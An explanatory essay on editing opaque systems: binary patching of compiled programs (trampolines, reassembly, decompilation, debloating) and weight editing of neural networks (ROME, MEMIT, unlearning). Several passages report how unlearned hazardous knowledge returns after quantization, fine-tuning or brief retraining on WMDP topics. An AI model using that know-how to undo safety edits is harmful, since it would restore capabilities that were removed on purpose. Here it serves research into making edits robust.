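# Removing a flaw by editing compiled programs and neural network weights

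## Two kinds of opaque system and three ways an edit can fail

Software engineers sometimes fix a program with a binary patch, which changes the compiled program, or binary, without going back to the source code that programmers wrote. A binary contains the machine instructions and data that the computer uses, but not the source code. Machine-learning researchers do something comparable with a weight edit, which changes a trained neural network's parameters, the numbers inside it, to alter one behaviour, such as correcting a wrong answer or removing a dangerous skill. In both cases, the editor wants to change only the target behaviour and keep everything else the program or network did before, which is its retained behaviour. This is difficult because the editor seldom understands the whole program or network.

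### Compiled programs

Programmers write source code in a language such as C, using named variables, comments, loops that repeat a block of code, and conditionals that run a block only under some condition. A compiler translates the source code into a binary, a set of processor instructions that can run without the names or comments. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (2026) reports that variable names, function names, comments and much of the type information (such as whether four bytes hold a whole number or an address) are often missing from the binary or survive only in part. Loops and conditionals become jumps between addresses. Compilers also rearrange code for speed, for example by copying functions into the places that call them, unrolling loops and dropping code that has no effect (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026, in *SoK*, a review of source-code recovery). Since many different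 source programs can yield the same binary, no tool can reliably recover the original.

Each instruction in a binary, though, has an exact meaning. The worked example in the essay *Editing binaries* is a program of a few lines that prints "got an arg" if the user typed anything after its name and "no args" otherwise. One instruction is the seven bytes 81 7d f8 01 00 00 00, which make the processor compare the number at a certain place in memory with 1. Changing the 01 to 06 makes the program print "no args" unless the user supplies at least six arguments. The edit is easy because the program is tiny and its source code is available. In a binary with thousands of functions, the same bytes still compare a number with 1, but the reader has to work out what that number represents and which other parts of the program depend on it.

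Decompilers help with this by turning a binary back into something like source code. Traditional decompilers leave many gaps in their output, which they fill with invented variable names such as uVar1 and placeholder types such as undefined4 (*When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, 2026). AI has made the job much easier. In *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, Koebler (2026) reported the closure of a site where volunteers rebuilt the source code of games. Its administrator wrote that a moderately sized game used to take years, and that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra speed up the work significantly when people guide and review them.

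Recovered code can still mislead an editor, because it may read well and compile while behaving slightly differently from the binary. Kohli and colleagues tested eight AI-based methods on 45,000 samples, compiled from 500 C functions in many configurations. The best method's code passed behavioural tests for 58% of samples, and results got worse as compilers optimized more heavily. That method used a 31-billion-parameter open-weight model, so the figure probably understates what the strongest models can do. But each sample was a single function, and a real patch has to fit into a whole program.

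### Neural networks

A neural network has no source code. In its simplest form, it is a sequence of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and another stored number called a bias, and passes each sum through a fixed function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The results, called activations, are the input to the next layer. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, and large language models have billions of them. Training sets their values automatically. It starts from random values and repeatedly adjusts them in whatever direction reduces the error on a set of examples. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen set. Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge or a chosen capability from a model.

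In the 2022 note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares a network's parameters to a program's binary and its activations to the program's memory. A reader can't interpret the statement y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for, or a weight without understanding the activations it connects. Someone reading a binary can usually divide memory into separate variables, since most bytes hold one thing. A network's activations are harder to divide because many neurons (single positions in a list of activations) respond to several unrelated things.

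The binary has the advantage here because its variables once had names that some programmer knew, so the reverse engineer is recovering a meaning that existed. A weight's arithmetic is just as exact as an instruction's, but the weight never had an agreed meaning to recover. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) points out that larger units, such as neurons, attention heads (the parts that move information between words) and whole layers, do not always correspond to single computations either, and that the parameters form one long vector with no obvious division into parts. The paper's own method looks for a better division. As a proof of concept, the researchers used it to rewrite by hand how a small language model, with 67 million parameters, predicts emotions. *A Philosophy of Model Editing*, an essay published through a machine-learning conference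 (ICLR Blogposts), gives the example that no particular spot in a network holds "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris".

Quantization stores weights at lower precision to save memory, typically by dividing their range into equal steps and rounding each weight to the nearest one. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) gives the width of a step as the largest absolute weight divided by 2^(N−1), where N is the number of bits. If the largest absolute weight is 0.8, a step is 0.00625 wide at eight bits and 0.1 wide at four. If an edit then changes a weight from 0.31 to 0.32, eight-bit rounding keeps the two values distinct, but four-bit rounding turns both into 0.3, which erases the edit to that weight.

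### Why anyone edits such things

The alternative to editing is to correct the source and recompile, or to correct the training data and retrain, but often nobody can do this or nobody will pay for it. DARPA's *Rapidly Patching Legacy Software Vulnerabilities in Mission-Critical Systems* (2019), an announcement by the US military's research agency, describes equipment in power grids and transport that operators expect to run for decades. Even when engineers know how to fix the source, vendors are slow to produce patches for every deployed device, and the software stays vulnerable for months or years. In other cases the vendor no longer exists, or the program is closed-source and its maker does not care about the bug.

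In November 2017, Microsoft fixed a security hole in Equation Editor, an old Office component it had last built in 2000. Kolsek (2017), in *Did Microsoft Just Manually Patch Their Equation Editor Executable?*, compared the old and new files and found every function at the same address, including the ones that had changed. A compiler working from altered source would almost certainly have shifted some of them, so Kolsek concluded that someone had overwritten the instructions by hand. Several readers guessed that Microsoft no longer had the source. Another, who claimed to have made many such patches at Microsoft, suggested that the company wanted to avoid a rebuild, because newer tools can introduce changes of their own and it would then have to recreate the full set of tests. If that is right, a small edit is sometimes the cautious choice even when the source is available.

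For networks, the main reason is cost. Retraining a large model from scratch without the offending data can cost many millions of dollars, which is too much to spend on each complaint. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) lists privacy, copyright and safety among the problems people hope unlearning will solve.

### Flaws and capabilities, suppression and deletion

Fixing a flaw is different from removing a capability. Equation Editor had a flaw in how it copied a font name into a fixed space in memory. It didn't check that the name would fit, so an overlong name in a malicious document could overwrite neighbouring data and let an attacker run code. The repaired program should still handle fonts, but safely. Two months after the repair, Microsoft removed a capability by deleting Equation Editor from Office. In a network, a wrong answer to "What is the capital of Italy?" is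 a flaw, and the person editing it knows the right answer. Knowledge useful for building weapons is a capability. Researchers often measure it with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and try to lower a model's score while keeping its other scores up. Removing a capability is harder to specify because the border between hazardous and ordinary biology is not sharp, and the model has to fail on every hazardous question, however it is put.

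An edit can suppress a behaviour, which stops it from showing, or delete it, which removes what the artifact needs to produce it. In the toy program above, someone could suppress "Got an arg" by replacing the 1 in the comparison with the largest number that fits. The message would never appear again, but its text and the instructions that print it would still be in the file, and another small edit could make the program print it again. Overwriting the text and those instructions would be deletion. In a binary, one can at least see which of the two has happened.

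The difference is harder to see in a network. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) built one small enough to show it. It compresses sixteen features into four numbers and then reconstructs them, so the features have to share space. The researchers placed two features, A and B, in opposite directions along one axis. Removing B's direction from the internal representation more than doubled the error on A, from 0.0203 to 0.0457. Training only the output stage to suppress B did not affect A, and B seemed to be gone. The output detected B with a score of 0.505, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers restored a single number, the old bias of B's output, the score rose to 0.815.

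But when training could also change the earlier stage, at the same rate, B's internal signal shrank almost to nothing, and restoring the bias left detection at chance. More flexible detectors could still find traces of B in weakened representations, which suggests that suppression and deletion are the ends of a scale. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds a middle level, where the knowledge is weaker but still present. It places most methods based on gradient training at the suppression end and calls true forgetting in large models an open challenge. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tests image classifiers by restoring the internal features of the forgotten class and checking whether the network recognizes the class again.

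The distinction also matters for legal compliance. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* warns that people who treat removing information from the parameters and suppressing it in outputs as interchangeable will misjudge how far unlearning can help them comply with the law. For example, a filter that stops a model from reciting someone's medical record may satisfy one rule but not another.

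### Three questions to ask of an edit

An edit has a side effect when it changes behaviour it was meant to retain. The doubled error on A is a small example. Testers can compare the artifact before and after the edit, but only on inputs they think to try.

An incomplete fix stops the tested instance of a flaw but leaves other instances or other routes to it. A binary may contain the same faulty copying routine in five places, and a model that no longer answers a question in English may still answer it in French.

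Reversion is the return of the target behaviour after a later change, which need not be hostile. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that erased knowledge can re-emerge when someone fine-tunes a network on unrelated material. Compression can also cause reversion. Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, traced one such case to the unlearning software itself. Two widely used codebases can store weights during training in a 16-bit format so coarse that most small updates are lost to rounding, and 83% to 95% of the weights never change. The edit is then mostly in weights close to zero, where some four-bit formats erase it.

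One test used a model with seven billion parameters, trained to forget a set of news articles. Four-bit compression raised its score for reciting the text word for word by about 25 points out of 100. When only the rounding during training was changed, so that small updates survived on average, the same compression raised the score by about 2 points.

Deliberate recovery is a harsher test. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) took several unlearned models that started at about 40% accuracy on WMDP and briefly retrained them on the hazardous subject. All of them recovered some of what they had lost. Models treated with the paper's own method, LOCUS, generally recovered more slowly under strong retraining pressure, which the paper describes as resistance to recovery, not irreversible deletion.

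An edit can do well on any two of these questions and fail the third. For example, Microsoft's hand-made patch to Equation Editor in November 2017 left the program working and stayed in place. Microsoft added six length checks in two functions, though only one was needed to block the published attack. In *Micropatching Brings The Abandoned Equation Editor Back To Life*, Kolsek (2018) still counted eight more vulnerabilities reported after the patch. Kolsek's company, 0patch, wrote a repair for one of them. 0patch's *The Bug That Killed Equation Editor* describes the repair as logically identical to checks Microsoft had already added elsewhere in the program. The November patch was complete as a fix for the attack it was written for, but it did not rid the program of that type of error.

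Microsoft's next edit was to remove the program in January 2018, which dealt with every remaining hole, known or unknown. Microsoft's *Equation Editor*, a support page, gives security as the reason. As an immediate side effect, people could no longer use the program to edit their old formulas, though they could still see them. One user reported going back to Office 2000, which had received no security updates since 2009.

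0patch offered a third option, software that corrects the program in memory each time it runs. This closes the particular hole and lets users keep editing formulas. But the file on disk still contains the flaw, so if the user uninstalls 0patch's software, the hole reopens the next time Equation Editor starts.

None of these edits reached every copy. Mertens (2025) reported in *CVE-2017-11882 Will Never Die* that attackers were still spreading malware through the original flaw almost eight years after Microsoft had fixed it.

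## How a compiled program is edited without its source

The instructions and data in a program refer to one another by address. If someone inserts ten bytes in the middle of a binary, everything after them moves, and any jump, call or pointer that still relies on the old positions leads to the wrong place. *Runtime Software Patching*, a survey by Islam, Prokhorenko and Babar (2022), identifies this as the main complication in patching binaries. Some editing techniques avoid the problem by leaving everything where it was, while others move code and then try to repair every reference to it.

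The aim is usually a micropatch, which *Applicable Micropatches and Where to Find Them* (Malone, Wang et al., 2021) defines as a change that fixes a vulnerability without altering anything else the program does. A micropatch is easier to check than a new version of the whole program, but often hard to get. Of 6,480 vulnerabilities published over four months, only 397 came with a link to a specific change in a version-controlled source repository. Many other fixes existed only as part of a larger update, so an editor would have had to separate the repair from the developers' other changes.

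### Overwriting bytes in place

The simplest edit replaces some bytes without changing the file's length, like the change from 01 to 06 in the toy program above. It can alter a constant, reverse a condition or replace a message with one of the same length or shorter. An editor can also disable an instruction by overwriting it with NOPs, instructions that do nothing.

To edit a compiled program without its source, the editor has to find the right bytes and know exactly how the processor encodes instructions. In *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?*, Chacón Sartori (2026) gave language models small programs of about 1.5 kilobytes, written out as bits, and asked for changes in behaviour. Changing "smaller than" to "larger than" meant changing one byte. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded almost every time, even without a listing of the instructions, and ten of its 11 failures differed by one bit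 from the compiler's own edit. On the processor used, a comparison that allows for negative numbers differs by one bit from one that treats every number as positive. A program with that bit wrong works on small positive numbers but fails on negative ones.

Weaker models often got the byte order wrong. The file stores each instruction with its least significant byte first, but a disassembler, which translates the bytes into readable instructions, prints the most significant byte first. Models that copied bytes from the disassembler's listing therefore searched for sequences that did not occur in the file. This mistake does no damage because the edit can't be applied.

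Adding a new check in place is harder because the check needs room. In one run, a model replaced the instruction that sets the frame pointer with the new check. The frame pointer is a register that marks where a function's local data lies. The program passed its tests, but the same edit would break a function that used the frame pointer afterwards.

### Jumping to new code

When the new code doesn't fit, the editor can put it in an unused area and overwrite one original instruction with a jump to it. The new code, called a trampoline, does its own work, runs the overwritten instruction if the program still needs it, and jumps back.

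Suppose a program for x86-64, the usual processor family in PCs and servers, copies a name into a 64-byte space without checking the name's length. A routine at 0x401060 does the copying, and the program calls it from 0x401136. The call instruction is five bytes long, and so is a jump, so the editor can overwrite the call with a jump to a bounds check placed at 0x405000.

The jump begins with the byte E9. The other four bytes hold the displacement, the distance to the target, which the processor counts from the next instruction. That instruction is at 0x401136 + 5, or 0x40113B. The displacement is therefore 0x405000 − 0x40113B = 0x3EC5, and with the least significant byte first, the whole jump is E9 C5 3E 00 00. If the program passes the name's length in register rdx (registers are the processor's own small storage slots), the trampoline could look like this:

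| Address | Bytes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0x405000 | 48 83 FA 40 | compare the length in rdx with 64 |
| 0x405004 | 77 05 | if it is larger, skip the next five bytes |
| 0x405006 | E8 55 C0 FF FF | call the copying routine at 0x401060 |
| 0x40500B | E9 2B C1 FF FF | jump back to 0x40113B |

The call does the same thing as before, but its bytes differ from the E8 25 FF FF FF at its old address. A call also stores its target as a distance from the next instruction, so the old bytes at the new address would have called 0x404F30, where there may be no routine. A one-bit mistake is possible here too. Changing 77 to 7F makes the comparison treat the length as a number that can be negative, so −1 passes the check. The copying routine then treats −1 as a very large positive number and writes far past the end of the space.

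The patch also depends on the editor having correctly inferred that the space is 64 bytes long, that rdx holds the length, and that later code still works if the copying never happens.

The jump in this example fits because it replaces a single instruction of the same length. Suppose instead that those five bytes held two instructions, three bytes at 0x401136 and two bytes at 0x401139, and that a loop elsewhere jumps to 0x401139. Execution that arrives from above still reaches the trampoline, but the loop's jump lands on the last two bytes of the new jump, which are 00 00. The processor reads them as an instruction to add a number to the byte at the address in register rax. The program may crash, or change an unrelated byte and keep running. To prevent this, the editor has to know every place that a jump can land, but some programs calculate their jump targets only as they run.

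A trampoline can also overwrite a register that other code still needs. Suppose the limit is not always 64, so the new code loads it from memory into register rbx before comparing. On x86-64 Linux, a function must leave rbx unchanged when it returns to its caller. If the patched function doesn't already save rbx, and the caller keeps a loop counter there, the size limit overwrites the counter. The caller then continues from the wrong item, perhaps thousands of instructions after the patch. The trampoline can save rbx and restore it afterwards, but its author has to realize that this is necessary.

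E9Patch, a tool that Duck, Gao and Roychoudhury (2020) describe in *Binary Rewriting without Control Flow Recovery*, doesn't need to guess where jumps land. It treats every instruction as a possible target and ensures that each one either still works as before or does what the patch requires, so it can't overwrite two shorter instructions with a five-byte jump. One solution, which *MallocSan* (2026) also uses, is to let the jump overlap the next instruction without changing it. If a three-byte instruction is followed by one that starts with the bytes 48 83, the tool replaces the first with E9 and two bytes of its choice, and the existing 48 83 complete the jump's displacement. The next instruction stays intact, but the trampoline must lie within one particular range of 65,536 addresses, which may be unusable. *MallocSan* can also place a two-byte short jump at the site and a full jump in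 nearby padding, the filler that compilers leave between functions.

Duck and colleagues used a more elaborate version to repair a program that kept using memory after releasing it. The developers' fix added one line of source code. In the binary, the instruction to replace was only two bytes long, and none of the simpler methods worked. E9Patch replaced it with a short jump into the middle of a neighbouring instruction 112 bytes further on. It then replaced that neighbour with two overlapping jumps, one to a copy of the neighbour and one to the repair. Duck and colleagues call the result "essentially spaghetti code", but every old jump target still works. E9Patch assumes that the program never reads its own instructions as data, as a program that checks itself for tampering would.

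Trampolines are attractive mainly because they require little knowledge of the rest of the program. They work best for adding code. Schulte, Brown and Folts (2022) point out in *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of x86-64 Binary Rewriters* that trampolines offer no easy way to move, optimize or remove the original code.

### Taking the program apart and reassembling it

Reassembly lets an editor insert or delete code anywhere. A tool disassembles the binary into text and replaces the addresses with labels such as L1129. The editor changes the text, and an assembler turns the edited text back into a binary, working out a new address for every label. If the tool has labelled everything correctly, references still point to the right places after code has moved.

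The hard part is deciding which numbers are addresses. The address in the worked example, 0x401136, is also the number 4,198,710, which a program might store as an account balance in cents. If the tool mistakes the balance for an address and the editor inserts 16 bytes before that address, the balance goes up by 16 cents. If the number is the address of a function and the tool leaves it unchanged, the program jumps to 16 bytes before the function. In *Ramblr*, Wang, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2017) found both kinds of mistake when they tried an earlier reassembly method on real programs.

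Many modern programs can load at any address, so they carry a list of the absolute addresses that need adjusting at start-up. A reassembler can use the list to identify which stored numbers are addresses, but not always what they refer to. *Reassembly is Hard* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a loop that prints a 16-byte message and stops at the address just after it. That address is also where the next block of data begins. If a tool labels it as the start of the next block, the program works until someone inserts data between the message and that block. The loop then prints the inserted data too. The researchers tested existing reassemblers on 14,688 binaries and found labelling errors in all of them.

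Jump tables cause similar trouble. A compiler often turns a choice between many cases into a table of distances, one for each case, and may leave no record of where the table ends. *Towards Sound Reassembly of Modern x86-64 Binaries* (Kim, Kim and Cha, 2025) shows a table of 21 entries followed directly by an unrelated array whose numbers also look like valid distances. A tool that reads too far alters the array, while stopping too early leaves some cases jumping to old addresses. The paper's tool, SURI, considers every possible entry instead of guessing where the table ends. It reassembled all 9,600 test programs correctly, but it works only on Linux programs built with a particular Intel security feature, which makes compilers mark the places that computed calls can enter. It also does not cover hand-written assembly or programs that modify themselves.

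A test that takes a program apart and puts it back unchanged can miss these errors, because a wrongly labelled address is still correct if nothing has moved. Schulte and colleagues noticed that rewriters' mistakes often caused no failures for this reason. The tests in *Datalog Disassembly* (2019) instead add eight NOPs after every eight instructions to shift code throughout the program, then run the program's original tests.

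A tool can also reassemble only the part of a program that needs fixing. *Match & Mend* (Jänich, Sievers and Kinder, 2025) does this for cheap internet-connected devices, such as cameras and routers, whose makers no longer update them. Much of the software on these devices is open source, so the researchers can compile a repaired version of the vulnerable library. Their tool compares this version with the library on the device, finds the blocks of instructions that differ, and transplants the repaired blocks into the device's library.

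Even a few transplanted instructions can change size. In the paper's example, a conditional jump takes 16 bits in the repaired library because its target is close by, but it needs 32 bits in its new location because the target is much further away. Everything after the jump moves by two bytes, so the tool also has to correct the distance used by a later instruction to load a number. The tool must also match the two libraries correctly, which can be harder if the device's maker used different compiler settings or made private changes. If the tool pairs the wrong variables, the transplanted check tests the wrong variable.

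### Decompiling one function

Many programmers who can write a bounds check in C cannot write one in machine instructions. They can instead decompile the faulty function, change the C code, compile it and link the result back into the binary. In *Automatically Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Binary Programs via Partially Recompilable Decompilation*, Reiter, Tay and colleagues (2022) restrict this to a few functions because decompiling and recompiling a whole program almost never works.

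SCRIBE (Dai, Priyadarshan and colleagues, 2026) follows the same approach. It first repairs the decompiler's invalid C, such as an array declaration with its parts in the wrong order. The user then edits the function, and SCRIBE compiles it and connects its calls and variables to their existing addresses in the binary. If the new function is too big for the old space, SCRIBE puts it in padding or adds a new section to the file. It leaves a jump at the function's old address, so callers still reach the new version, even if they use a stored pointer that no tool has identified.

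In Reiter and colleagues' tool, the new function needs extra arguments that give the locations of other parts of the program. The old function's space must hold both the jump to the new function and the instructions that set up these arguments, which take seven bytes for each reference. The tool therefore skips functions shorter than 45 bytes.

The worst mistakes are in code that compiles without errors or warnings. Dai and colleagues give an example from a function that prepares settings for computing a hash, a short fingerprint of some data. In the original source, the settings are a 64-byte struct, a group of fields that C stores together in a fixed order. The function fills in the struct and passes its address to a second function, which requires all 64 bytes to be there.

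The decompiler does not recognize the struct and shows seven separate arrays instead. The decompiled code fills in each array and passes the address of the first to the second function. This looks equivalent to the original program because the arrays lie next to one another in the original binary. Every line is valid C, but C doesn't require a compiler to keep separate variables side by side. When Dai and colleagues recompiled the code without their corrections, the compiler put the first array near the top of the function's stack space (its temporary working memory) and the second array 56 bytes below it.

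The second function still reads 64 bytes from the address it receives, but only the first four are correct. The rest are whatever lies above the first array, so the hash is wrong. If the second function wrote to the struct instead of reading it, it would overwrite that other data, which could include the address the program should return to. The compiler can't warn about this because nothing in the C code shows that the seven arrays belong together.

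SCRIBE solves the problem without recovering the struct. It reads each variable's position from the original binary and makes the compiler use it. The seven arrays remain separate in the C code, but they are side by side in memory again.

Decompilers also miscount the arguments that functions take. SCRIBE errs toward passing too many, because the function won't read the extra registers. If the new code passes too few, the function reads whatever the missing argument's register last held. SCRIBE can't correct every error. Some functions return a pair of values in two registers, rax and rdx, and half of the result is lost when the decompiler treats rdx as scratch space, as it sometimes does.

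These errors are especially confusing because they look like mistakes in the patch. Dai and colleagues gave 18 people and three language models faulty functions to repair, with and without SCRIBE. Without SCRIBE, both groups tended to start with a correct fix, but they abandoned it and tried worse ones when the recompiled program failed for other reasons.

Even with the layout preserved, the programmer has to recognize what the decompiled code refers to. One repair in the study added a check that a field called "file" was not empty. In the decompiled code, the field appeared without its name, as v37[2], the third slot of an array. A check on v37[3] would also have compiled but left the flaw in place.

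### Removing code that nobody needs

Debloating tools remove features instead of repairing them, so that attackers have less code to exploit. They can choose what to remove by analysing the program's structure or by watching it run. In a structural analysis, the tool follows every call and jump from the program's starting point and marks any code it can't reach as unneeded. This is safe only if it finds all the calls. When a program selects a function from a table as it runs, the tool has to keep every function that might be selected, or risk removing one that the program needs.

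A tool that monitors the program as it runs needs examples of what to keep. The user runs the features they want, the tool records which instructions execute, and all other instructions become candidates for removal. This can remove far more code, including working features that this user never uses. It can also remove code the user needs. If someone runs the toy program only without arguments, the tool doesn't record the instructions that print "got an arg" and may remove them. In a larger program, it might remove the code that handles a full disk or a damaged file, which ordinary example runs seldom reach. Some tools therefore also keep code that seems closely related to what ran, such as the other branch of a condition, but this leaves more unwanted code in the program.

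Once a tool has chosen the code to remove, it may still not delete it from the file. Deleting a function would move everything after it, and the tool would then have to solve the labelling problems of reassembly. Overwriting the function's bytes is safer because it removes the instructions while keeping the file the same size. NOPs are a poor filler because a program that reached the overwritten function by mistake would run through them into the next one. A better filler is int3, a one-byte instruction that normally stops the program.

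Other edits only suppress the flawed code, as raising the number in the toy program's comparison would. Islam and colleagues describe temporary fixes of this kind for software that has to keep running. The patch turns off the vulnerable feature immediately, and the developers write a proper repair later. Until then, users go without the feature, and an attacker who finds another route to the flawed code can still exploit that code.

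## How a network's weights are edited

Changing one byte in a binary can reverse a comparison, but networks rarely contain anything so easy to edit. Researchers therefore start from the behaviour they want and work out which weight changes would produce it. They mostly use locate-then-edit methods to correct facts and unlearning to remove a whole subject. Locate-then-edit methods pick one or a few layers and calculate a change to their weights.

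### Finding the place

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state, and every layer adds its output to those numbers. Each layer has attention heads and an MLP, which handles each token separately. The MLP's first matrix turns the hidden state into a long list of activations, and its second matrix turns those activations into the output.

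Current locate-then-edit methods descend from ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). To find where a model recalls a fact, they ran GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run was normal. The second added random noise to the tokens of "Space Needle", which made the answer "Seattle" less likely. The third kept the noise but restored one hidden state from the normal run, to see how much of the lost probability returned.

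Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the layer 15 hidden state at the last token of the subject's name brought back 8.7 points. MLP outputs at that token accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention outputs for only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name.

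### The rank-one update

ROME treats the MLP's second matrix, W, as a store that maps keys to values. The key k is the list of activations that goes into W, and the value v is the output, so Wk = v. For the Space Needle, the key comes from the end of the name, and later layers turn the value into "Seattle". W has no separate slot for each key, so every key uses the same weights.

To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first computes a key k∗ for the subject and a value v∗ for the new fact, before changing any weights. The activations vary with the words before the name, so ROME averages them over 50 short random texts that end in "Space Needle" to get k∗. For v∗, it searches for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when substituted for the MLP's real output. The search also penalizes changes in how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the model should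 still describe a tower.

The remaining step is to find a new matrix Ŵ that sends k∗ to v∗ and disturbs other keys as little as possible. Let K be a matrix with the layer's existing keys as its columns, and V the matrix of their values. Meng and colleagues assume that training has already made W the best fit, meaning that it minimizes the total squared error ‖WK − V‖². At the minimum the derivative is zero, which gives

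WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

where ᵀ means transposed, with rows and columns swapped. Ŵ should minimize the same error but must also satisfy Ŵk∗ = v∗ exactly. The standard way to add such a condition, a Lagrange multiplier, introduces an unknown vector Λ:

ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk∗ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing C for KKᵀ, leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk∗ᵀ. Multiplying both sides by C⁻¹, the inverse of C, gives Ŵ − W = Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ, because C is symmetric. The condition Ŵk∗ = v∗ then fixes Λ as (v∗ − Wk∗) divided by the number k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗. The complete update is

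Ŵ − W = (v∗ − Wk∗)(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

The first bracket is the difference between the value the editor wants and the value the layer now gives. The second determines how much of that difference is added to the layer's output for each key, and the division ensures that all of it is added for k∗. The resulting matrix is called "rank-one" because every column is a multiple of the same vector.

C is the covariance of the keys, calculated without subtracting their average. It records which directions the layer's inputs usually point in. Nobody has a list of the keys from training, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text. Bau Lab's *Factual Association* describes C⁻¹k∗ as the "unskewed" direction of the new key.

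### How an edit leaks to other keys

For example, suppose W is a two-by-two matrix that doubles every key, so it maps k∗ = (1, 0) to (2, 0), and the editor wants the value to be v∗ = (2, 1). The difference between the new value and the old one is (0, 1). If C is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, then C⁻¹k∗ is (1, 0) and the denominator is 1. The update puts a 1 in the bottom-left corner of W and doesn't change the other three numbers.

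| Key | Value before | Value after | Share of the change | Share if (0.6, 0.8) is common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (1.2, 1.6) | (1.2, 2.2) | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | 0 | −0.64 |

The key (0.6, 0.8) also receives 0.6 of the edit because it overlaps with k∗ by that much. This side effect is unintended, but it follows from the arithmetic even when the edit is made correctly. Only a key with no overlap, such as (0, 1), is unaffected.

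The last column shows how C helps when the layer's existing keys are (1, 0), (0, 1) and nine copies of (0.6, 0.8). The formula protects the common key, (0.6, 0.8), whose share falls from 0.6 to about 0.09. But (0, 1), which was unaffected before, receives −0.64 of the change. The unwanted change now falls mostly on a rare input, which a tester is less likely to check.

In a real model, keys have thousands of entries, and similar subjects tend to have similar keys. Meng and colleagues therefore built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false facts that includes questions about similar subjects. After ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more likely than the old one in practically every case, and in 96.4% of reworded prompts. For similar subjects, the correct answer was more likely than the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before any edit. When they changed Pierre Curie's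 field to medicine, ROME left the physicist Robert Millikan's field unchanged, while several rival methods changed it to medicine or biology.

Too little overlap between keys is also a problem. *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) gives the example of editing a model to place Slovenia in Antarctica, which often fails if the prompt says "Republic of Slovenia". The longer name produces a different key, which may receive only part of the change. Ideally, keys would overlap heavily for different names of the same thing and very little for different things, but the model's activations determine both.

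A ROME edit also changes a fact in only one direction. The model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

The derivation does not require the old fact to disappear. The condition Ŵk∗ = v∗ concerns only one layer's output for one key, so an edit can satisfy it regardless of what the other layers still store about Seattle. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) add in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* that the objective includes cases where the model should produce the new answer but none where it should not. They argue that this rewards any shortcut from the subject's name to the new word, whether or not the model has understood the sentence.

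### Making thousands of edits

ROME was not designed for repeated use. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) applied it 10,000 times in a row to GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. The edited model gave the new answer for 21.0% of the facts, fewer than the 26.4% the original model already got right. Accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 0.9%.

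Their own method, MEMIT, calculates all the edits together. It drops ROME's exact condition and minimizes the total squared error over the old keys and the new ones. The resulting change to W is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the new keys, and the columns of R are the differences between the wanted and current values. C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over sampled keys, multiplied by a number λ that sets how much the old keys count. A typical λ is 15,000. A larger λ protects existing behaviour more but weakens the edits. In the two-dimensional example, if C₀ were a quarter of the identity matrix, (1, 0) would receive 80% of the change it needs and (0.6, 0.8) would receive 48%.

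MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first finds a hidden state at layer 8 that would make the model give the new answer. It then edits layer 3 to close one sixth of the gap between the current hidden state and that target. Since this changes the keys in every later layer, MEMIT runs the model again before editing layer 4 to close one fifth of the remaining gap. It continues this way until layer 8, which closes the rest. If each edit closes exactly its intended share, the six layers contribute equally, and no single matrix has to change very much.

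With this method, GPT-J gave the new answer for 96.7% of the 10,000 facts and for 89.7% of the reworded questions. Accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6%, close to its level before the edits. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) showed that using a squared-error objective and spreading the edit over layers are separate choices. It also introduced EMMET, which keeps ROME's exact conditions but edits many facts at once.

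These methods are still the basis of current ones. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) expresses them in a single formula with one weight for new facts and another for old ones. As the weight on new facts grows without limit, the formula becomes ROME or EMMET. As the weight on old facts grows, it becomes AlphaEdit, a 2025 method whose null-space constraint allows only changes that preserve the values of the sampled old keys. The researchers used MEMIT, EMMET and AlphaEdit as base editors and report that the best versions for repeated editing also protect the keys of earlier edits.

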